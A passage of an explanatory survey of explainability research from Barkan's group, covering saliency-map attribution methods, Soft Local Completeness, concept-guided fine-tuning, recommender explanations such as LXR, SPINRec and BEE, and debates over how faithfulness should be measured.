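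For the other method, described in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning* (2024), Barkan, Toib and colleagues trained a second model to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the language model's prediction almost unchanged. Reversing the mask, so that only the discarded tokens remain, must also change the prediction substantially, which guards against masks that discard important words. They tested the method on both main types of language model: encoders, like BERT, which read a whole text at once, and decoders, which generate text one token at a time.

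### Soft Local Completeness

IIA doesn't guarantee completeness, because it integrates products of maps and gradients instead of plain gradients. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argued that completeness is too weak a requirement. Multiplying a set of attributions by the right number can make it complete. Even a map that gives every pixel the same score can be complete, though it explains nothing. They also noted that several methods without completeness do well in tests.

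They instead require completeness for parts of the image. If the program blacks out some regions, the scores of the pixels still visible should add up to the model's class probability for the masked image minus its probability for an all-black one.

In their illustration, a model's response to a photograph of an owl is 0.8. The response stays at 0.8 for three copies of the photograph, each with a different region blacked out. The scores of the visible pixels must therefore add up to 0.8 in all four pictures. If no score is negative, only pixels in the strip visible in every picture can have a score above zero, and that strip contains the owl.

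Usually no map can satisfy every such condition. Suppose an image has an owl in each half, and either owl alone is enough for a response of 0.8. Each half should then add up to 0.8, but so should the whole image. The method therefore only tries to make the errors small, which is why its name includes "soft". It minimises

(1/2|M|) · Σₘ (1/|m|) · (r(xᵐ) − a·m)²

where M is the set of masks, |m| is the number of pixels that mask m leaves visible, r(xᵐ) is the response to the masked image, and a·m is the sum of the visible pixels' scores. The difference in the last bracket is the "completeness gap". If four visible pixels add up to 0.4 and the response is 0.8, the gap is 0.4, and a full correction for that mask alone adds 0.1 to each pixel. Two further terms favour smooth maps with few high scores.

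In the experiments, the program used 1,000 random masks and made 500 rounds of corrections, according to the supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* (2025). It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose internals are not accessible.

On 10,000 ImageNet images, the method scored 66.51 on insertion for the transformer ViT-Small, against 60.80 for the best earlier method, and 12.47 on deletion, against 14.86. These figures cannot be compared with those for IIA. Transformer Attribution, an older method, scored 45.72 on insertion for ViT-Small in the 2023 paper and 56.41 in this one.

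The test also resembles the training, since both black out parts of an image and record the model's response. Haddad and colleagues therefore also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds from which a program can remove whole parts such as the beak. The models see birds with missing parts during training, so these images are not new to them. The lead was smaller there, at 0.78 against 0.73 on a ResNet and 0.88 against 0.87 on ViT-Base. An earlier method from Barkan's group, Deep Integrated Explanations, matched human outlines of the objects better, with an overlap of 0.66 against 0.56. Haddad and colleagues argued that a model may rely on only part of an object, so matching its outline doesn't make an explanation better.

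Others put more weight on completeness. *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, a paper on methods that use activation maps, has the subtitle "Completeness as the Key to Faithfulness". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used.

Soft Local Completeness was also the main subject of Barkan's seminar in January 2026. The abstract that Ben-Gurion University posted adds the causal claim that the method's attributions "effectively estimate the density of the average treatment effect of input features". In a medical trial, the average treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between getting a treatment and not getting it. Here the treatment would be showing the model part of the image, and the density would be the effect per pixel.

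The ICCV paper doesn't make this claim, and the supplement's contents list has no section on causation, so the claim seems to be a later addition. It is plausible because the method hides patches at random, much as a trial assigns treatments at random. But the abstract contains no proof, and the effect on the model's output would be that of blacking out parts of the image, which may differ from the effect of removing them in some other way.

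### Using attributions to change a model

Attributions can also show that a model relies on the wrong things, such as the background behind an animal. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses them to correct this in vision transformers. It was accepted for CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference.

First, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. An image model then finds these features in each training picture and marks them in a mask. Nobody has to draw the masks by hand. Finally, the program adjusts the classifier so that its own attributions match the mask. The training signal has three parts:

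- The concept term, −(1/|S|) · Σ log Φₚ over the marked pixels S, rewards high attributions Φₚ on the features.
- The background term, −(1/|S̄|) · Σ log(1 − Φₚ) over the remaining pixels S̄, penalises attributions anywhere else.
- The classification term rewards confidence in the class the model already predicts, so that better-looking attributions don't come at the cost of accuracy.

The attributions come from AttnLRP, a method by other researchers that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Elisha and colleagues chose it partly because its attributions add up to the model's output. This is a form of completeness, which the three of them had called too weak on its own a year earlier. They also chose it because it gave better results than IIA on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models tend to get wrong. The tuned ViT-Base classified 27.82% of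 these images correctly with AttnLRP and 26.94% with IIA.

They tuned each model on only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes, and tested it separately on the other 500. The table shows how often ViT-Base's top prediction was correct before and after tuning.

| Test images | Classes used in tuning | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 14.86% → 22.95% | 17.20% → 25.43% |
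| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 36.03% → 43.51% | 34.33% → 41.01% |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 32.96% → 35.53% | 34.73% → 37.04% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 36.85% → 38.16% | 34.02% → 35.73% |
| ImageNet validation (ordinary photographs) | 82.02% → 82.39% | 81.04% → 81.33% |

The gains were about as large on unseen classes as on the others, so the model didn't just memorise where to look for particular objects. The improvements were largest for photographs with misleading backgrounds and small for drawings, which often have little background. Even after tuning, ViT-Base got about three-quarters of the ImageNet-A images wrong.

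The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The tuned ViT-Base's overall score on ImageNet-A should fall between its scores for the two halves, 22.95% and 25.43%, but the paper's other comparisons list it as 24.11%, 26.05% and 27.82%. Different training runs might explain the discrepancy.

On ImageNet-A, the improvement came mainly from teaching the model to ignore everything outside the mask, and less from marking individual features. Elisha and colleagues raised accuracy from 16.09% to 26.05% with concept masks, which mark individual features. Masks of whole objects raised it to 24.12%, about four-fifths of that gain. In another comparison, removing the background term cut accuracy from 24.11% to 19.14%, while removing the concept term left it almost unchanged at 24.10%.

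## How to tell whether an explanation is faithful

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Suppose an image network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A saliency map that highlights the dog's face would be plausible, because people recognise a husky by its face, but it would not be faithful. A faithful map would highlight the snow, and might look like a mistake. Researchers therefore test explanations on the model itself.

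### The deletion test

The deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. If the explanation is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for images. The program blacks out the top 10% of pixels, records the probability, blacks out the next 10%, and so on. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

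Suppose the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.95. With the map that highlights the snow, the probability might fall to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over the first four steps, an average of 0.2. With the map that highlights the face, it might fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, an average of 0.7. The snow map does better because its average is lower, even though it looks odd.

A photograph with blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall partly because the image looks strange. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They repeated their tests with blurring and with filled-in texture instead of black pixels, and got similar results.

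### LXR

Barkan and colleagues applied the test to recommender systems by treating a user's history as the image and each item in it as a pixel. Barkan, Bogina and colleagues introduced their method, Learning to eXplain Recommendations (LXR), at WWW 2024 in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*. LXR gives counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, such as "if you had not liked these films, the system would not have recommended this one." Gurevitch, Bogina and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *LXR*.

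LXR trains a second network, the explainer, which takes a user's history x and a recommended item y. It gives each item in the history a score between 0 and 1, and these scores form a mask m. The recommender itself stays fixed, but the explainer learns from its responses. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) built on LXR in *Why This, Not That?*, and their training objective includes two terms of this kind:

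- −log f(x ∘ m), which is low if the high-scoring items alone are enough for the recommender to score y highly
- log f(x ∘ (1 − m)), which is low if the recommender scores y poorly without those items

Here f is the recommender's score for y. If the score is 0.8 with only the chosen items and 0.1 without them, the two terms add up to 0.22 − 2.30 = −2.08. A poor choice of items, with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, gives 1.20 − 0.36 ≈ 0.85. Training pushes the explainer towards the lower total. Another term keeps the mask small.

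Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) compared LXR with other explanation methods in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, using MovieLens films and a matrix factorization recommender. They removed the films each method ranked highest from each user's history, step by step, and measured how often the recommended film stayed in the top five, where a lower percentage is better. Averaged over the steps, it stayed there in 46% of cases with LXR, against 64% with LIME-RS and 81% with SHAP, two adaptations of general explanation methods. DeepSHAP and FIA did slightly better than LXR, at 43%.

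Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026) reproduced LXR in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*. They removed items one at a time until the recommendation fell ten places. They also tried a much simpler explainer, which picks the past items whose embeddings are most similar to the recommended item's. With matrix factorization, this explainer beat LXR on all three datasets at explaining items from anywhere in the top ten, though it had the advantage of using the recommender's own embeddings. With a neural recommender, it did much worse than LXR on MovieLens. The study is not entirely independent, because Varasteh and Burke also worked with Koenigstein and Bogina on *Why This, Not That?*.

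In most of the tests by Varasteh and colleagues, most users needed more than five items removed. The researchers expect that people would struggle to follow an explanation that long, though they did not test this on users. *From Top-1 to Top-K*, by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), compared eleven counterfactual explainers, including LXR, and found that the trade-off between short explanations and effective ones depends heavily on the method and the test.

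### Shorter explanations and SPINRec

The original LXR metrics removed a percentage of a user's history at each step. This works for images, which usually have the same number of pixels, but histories vary in length, so ten per cent can be two films for one user and fifty for another.

Baklanov, Barkan and others revised the metrics at SIGIR 2025 in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*. As Barkan and colleagues describe them, the new metrics fix the number of items, K, and treat items that support a recommendation separately from those that count against it. There are four:

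- POS checks whether the recommendation stays in the top five, ten or twenty after the program removes the K most important items.
- DEL divides the recommender's score without those items by its original score.
- INS divides the score with only those items by the original score.
- CDCG is 1/log₂(1 + rank) after removal, so a fall from first place to seventh lowers it from 1 to 0.33.

*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, which Barkan and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, introduced SPINRec, a method that applies path integration to recommenders. Recommenders learn from what people didn't choose as well as from what they did. If the path starts from an empty history, which is the obvious baseline, an item the user never chose gets no attribution because it is zero at both ends of the path.

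SPINRec instead uses the histories of other real users as baselines. If a sampled user watched *Titanic* and the target user didn't, the entry for *Titanic* changes from 1 to 0 along the path, so its absence can affect the explanation. SPINRec makes one attribution map for each sampled user and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. The benefit of sampling more users levelled off at about ten.

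The table shows how often a recommended item stayed in the top five on Yahoo! Music data, so lower is better. The recommender was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses a user's history and rebuilds it.

| Method | Removal by percentage (average) | Top 2 items removed | Top 4 items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 40.2% | 83.4% | 67.1% |
| LXR | 39.3% | 87.8% | 76.0% |
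| FIA | 31.5% | 75.9% | 56.0% |
| Path integration, no sampling | 32.0% | 76.9% | 57.1% |
| SPINRec | 28.0% | 74.0% | 49.8% |

SPINRec did best in every column. The new metrics also changed the order of the other methods. When Barkan and colleagues removed items by percentage, LXR was slightly ahead of cosine similarity, which simply lists the most similar past items, but it was clearly behind when they removed two or four items.

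Unlike plain path integration, SPINRec uses real histories and picks the best of several maps. These two changes weren't tested separately in the comparison, so some of the gain may come from choosing among several maps. For matrix factorization on films, the gain almost disappeared, at 41.0% against 41.8% by the percentage method. In that case, removing the four films that SPINRec ranked highest still left the recommendation in the top five for 91% of users. Even the best method tested rarely found four films whose removal would have pushed the recommendation out of the top five.

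### BEE

BEE, a method for image networks that appeared in the Special Track on AI Alignment at AAAI 2025, extends the idea of choosing an explanation by its score. Barkan and colleagues started from the observation that no single baseline does best on every metric. They compared five types: random values, constant values, a blurred version of the input, a noisy version of it, and examples from the training data. BEE applies these to a layer inside the network rather than to the image. Noisy versions gave the best map 41% of the time on the insertion test, and random values did so 51% of the time on the deletion test.

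BEE learns which type of baseline to use for a given image and metric. For each training image it goes through this loop:

1. A helper network summarises the image as a list of numbers. The program estimates from this how well each baseline type will do, with some randomness so that it keeps trying types it is unsure about. It picks the type with the highest estimate.
2. It draws a baseline of that type and makes a saliency map by path integration.
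3. It scores the map on the chosen metric and turns the score into a reward of +1 or −1. A map that beats 80% of earlier ones has an 80% chance of earning +1.
4. It updates its estimate for that baseline type, and the helper network, to reflect the reward.

After training on 5,000 images, BEE draws eight baselines for each new image, makes eight maps and keeps the one that scores best. An optional version also keeps learning from the new image. On ResNet101, the standard version scored 11.19 on deletion, where lower is better, and the optional version scored 10.42, against 13.18 for IIA, the best earlier method. On insertion, where higher is better, they scored 51.15 and 51.73, against 48.14 for the best earlier method.

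### Does a higher score mean a more faithful explanation?

BEE chooses a map by its score on an image and then reports the score on the same image. IIA makes one map, while BEE has eight attempts. More attempts improve the result further, as these figures for the optional version show:

| Baselines drawn | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.98 | 50.94 |
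| 8 | 10.42 | 51.73 |
| 16 | 9.85 | 52.04 |
| 32 | 9.03 | 52.89 |
| 64 | 8.01 | 53.75 |

Going from eight baselines to 64 improved the deletion score by 2.4 points, nearly as much as BEE's original lead over IIA. Some of this gain may be real, since a wider search can find regions that matter more to the model's prediction. But it can also find regions whose removal happens to disrupt the prediction, and the deletion score improves in both cases. A better check would be to choose maps by one metric and score them on another, which the paper's results tables don't do.

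If an explanation is meant only to show which pixels lower the prediction when blacked out, a better deletion score makes it a better explanation, because that is what the score measures. The score is weaker evidence that the explanation shows why the model made its decision.

In the appendix, Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that people often want one explanation that does well on several metrics. They propose rewarding BEE for several at once, but warn that the metrics may conflict. They argue that adapting explanations to each metric is useful until researchers agree on one. This explains why they don't commit to a single metric, but not why a higher score would mean greater faithfulness.

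Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, either owl in the two-owl photograph is enough for a response of 0.8. One explanation marks the left owl, and the other marks both heads. Suppose the response is 0.5 with only the heads visible and 0.2 with only the heads hidden.

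- Sufficiency measures how much the response falls when only the marked parts remain, and a small fall is better. The left owl wins, with a fall of 0 against 0.3.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the marked parts disappear, and a large fall is better. The heads win, with a fall of 0.6 against 0.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that people should justify their choice of test by the setting in which the explanation is used. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and this requirement helps determine what a faithful explanation should show. BEE can adapt an explanation to a test, but people still have to justify using that test.

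### Which question a saliency map answers

Elisha, Cohen, Barkan and Koenigstein argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that people also need to know which question a map answers. "Why Husky?" is about one class. "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" is about a contrast, so the answer should leave out features that both breeds share. "Why Dog?" is about a group, so general dog features matter more than a husky's blue eyes. Their taxonomy therefore classifies questions by whether they involve a contrast and whether they concern a class or a group.

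Most existing tests cover only "Why Husky?", so Elisha and colleagues added four metrics, all of which black out the marked regions in steps. To make maps for the new questions, the team adapted existing methods, for example by explaining the husky score minus the Shih-tzu score instead of the husky score alone. The table compares IIA with Grad-CAM, a widely used older method, for ResNet-50 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Higher scores are better.

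| Question | Desired effect of blacking out the marked regions | IIA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Husky and not Shih-tzu? | Shih-tzu gains on husky | 24.98 | 21.86 |
| Why Husky and not other dogs? | Husky falls, other dogs rise | 5.14 | 4.63 |
| Why Dog? | Dog classes fall | 46.45 | 42.36 |
| Why Dog and not Cat? | Dog classes fall, cat classes rise | 35.78 | 32.30 |

IIA, the group's own method, scored best on all four metrics for every network and dataset they tested. Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher scores in the last two rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But each metric has its own formula, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable.

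IIA came third on CDROP, an older metric for contrasts, with 7.88 against 8.36 for Score-CAM and 8.11 for Grad-CAM. It was third on both convolutional networks and all three datasets. Elisha and colleagues say this ranking is inconsistent with how focused IIA's maps look, and suggest that CDROP penalises maps that mark only a few pixels.

They may be right about CDROP, but IIA's result is weak evidence for their view. A map can look plausible without being faithful. They also criticise CDROP for flaws it inherits from another metric, CAUC, yet IIA came first on CAUC, so the likelier cause of IIA's result is CDROP's adjustment for how many pixels a map marks. A fairer test would use images where researchers know which features separate the classes, and check which metric scores the correct maps highest.

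*Why This, Not That?* adapts LXR to the same kind of question about recommenders, namely why one item ranks above another. In the simplest version, each item in the user's history is scored by multiplying its importance for the higher-ranked item by one minus its importance for the lower-ranked one. A film with importance 0.9 for the higher item and 0.8 for the lower one scores only 0.18, because it supports both recommendations. A film with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.54.

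### What the explanations are for

Barkan and his co-authors give several reasons for explaining models. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* lists trust, finding biases and debugging, and suggests that explanations about groups could be useful in medical imaging and autonomous driving. The SPINRec paper adds accountability, user control and compliance with regulations. Apart from that mention of compliance, neither these papers nor his research page at the Open University of Israel states his views on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

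Other researchers doubt that explanations often serve such purposes. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them. They analysed papers from three leading conferences and surveyed people who work on explanation. In a blog post about the paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) reports that most of the conference papers proposed new methods, while very few dealt with definitions, evaluation or applications. Researchers often claimed that their methods would increase trust or help in high-stakes settings, but Srinivas saw few demonstrations of these benefits.

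Much of the group's work fits this description. IIA, BEE and SPINRec are new methods, and the main evidence for them is that they score better than older ones. Other papers respond to parts of the criticism. Soft Local Completeness proposes a more precise property for attributions to satisfy, and the taxonomy defines the questions that maps can answer. The LXR papers and the SIGIR 2025 metrics address evaluation.

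*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* has the clearest practical use, because it uses attributions to make image classifiers more accurate on difficult photographs. The benefits for people are less certain because the experiments on SPINRec and the taxonomy did not involve users. Varasteh and colleagues call user research essential for finding out whether explanations like LXR's work in practice.
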